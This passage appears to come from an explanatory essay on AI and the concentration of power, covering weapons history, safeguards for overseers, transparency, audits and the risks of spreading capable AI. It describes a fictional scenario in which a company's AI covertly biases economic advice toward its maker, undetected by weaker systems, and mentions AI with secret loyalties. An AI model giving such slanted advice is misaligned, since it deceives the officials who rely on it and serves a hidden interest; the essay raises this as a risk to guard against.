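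The history of weapons suggests that access to a technology matters as much as how powerful it is. *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts bronze with iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons and dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth spread more widely.

AI resembles iron in some ways and bronze in others. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and almost anyone can get them, as with iron. The computing power to run millions of copies is scarce, as bronze was. But iron also spread power because a ruler needed many men to carry the weapons, and those men could turn against him. A ruler with an army of AI-controlled drones would not face that risk, even if the software that ran them were free.

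### Safeguards and the risk of spreading dangerous tools

The most direct safeguard is to give capable AI to the people whose job is to check those in power. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing the best systems widely where this is safe. Where it isn't, developers would share them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Courts and opposition parties would need them too. Overseers need enough AI to keep up with the work they check; the county planners in the earlier example doubled their pace and still fell far behind.

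They also need AI that the people they oversee don't control. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a government council relies on AI from a company called Apex. When the president proposes to block one of Apex's mergers, the council's AI forecasts an economic collapse and the proposal is dropped. Nobody can tell that the advice favours Apex, because the systems that might detect the bias are less advanced. A legislature could reduce this danger by asking models from several rival developers the same question, though the rivals may share an interest in weak regulation.

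Transparency would help people notice a shift of power early. Developers could be required to report what their best models can do, how they use them internally and what rules they train them to follow. Some of this information could help rivals or hackers if published, but confidential inspections would let trusted outsiders examine evidence that a company won't publish. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would also help, though less so if AI replaces the employees who might have blown the whistle.

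Limits on who may direct AI systems could replace part of the check that people now provide by refusing orders. Developers could train military and government AI to decline unlawful orders, whoever gives them, and auditors could search for secret loyalties in these systems. An army could also require officials from separate branches of government to approve certain uses of force. Such rules work best where the law limits rulers. An AI system that strictly follows the law does not protect citizens of a dictatorship, and a government that controls the legislature could change the law before giving the order.

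Most of these ideas are untested. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem. Some safeguards could also shift power from one dangerous group to another. Close government supervision makes it harder for an AI company to seize power, but easier for officials to take control of the company's systems. Better security at AI companies would stop outsiders from tampering with models, but would slow the spread of useful technology to everyone else.

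Restricting who may develop AI could concentrate power too. For example, a law that let only three licensed companies build advanced models might prevent some accidents but would leave everyone dependent on those three. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence will make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

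The main objection to spreading strong AI is that it also spreads the means of harm. An AI system that can design a medicine may also be able to design a pathogen. Suppose each organisation with unrestricted access to such a system has an independent 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, through misuse, carelessness or theft. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.5 percent a year if five organisations have access, and 63 percent if 1,000 do. Concentrated control could also reduce the pressure to race ahead without proper safety tests, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

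Developers could restrict the most dangerous abilities and still give overseers strong systems for law, accounting and administration. A legislature can examine a budget, and a court can review 10,000 tax audits, without AI that helps with pathogens or hacking. Cybersecurity is harder to divide this way, because an auditor who searches a military system for hidden weaknesses needs much the same skills as someone trying to break into it.
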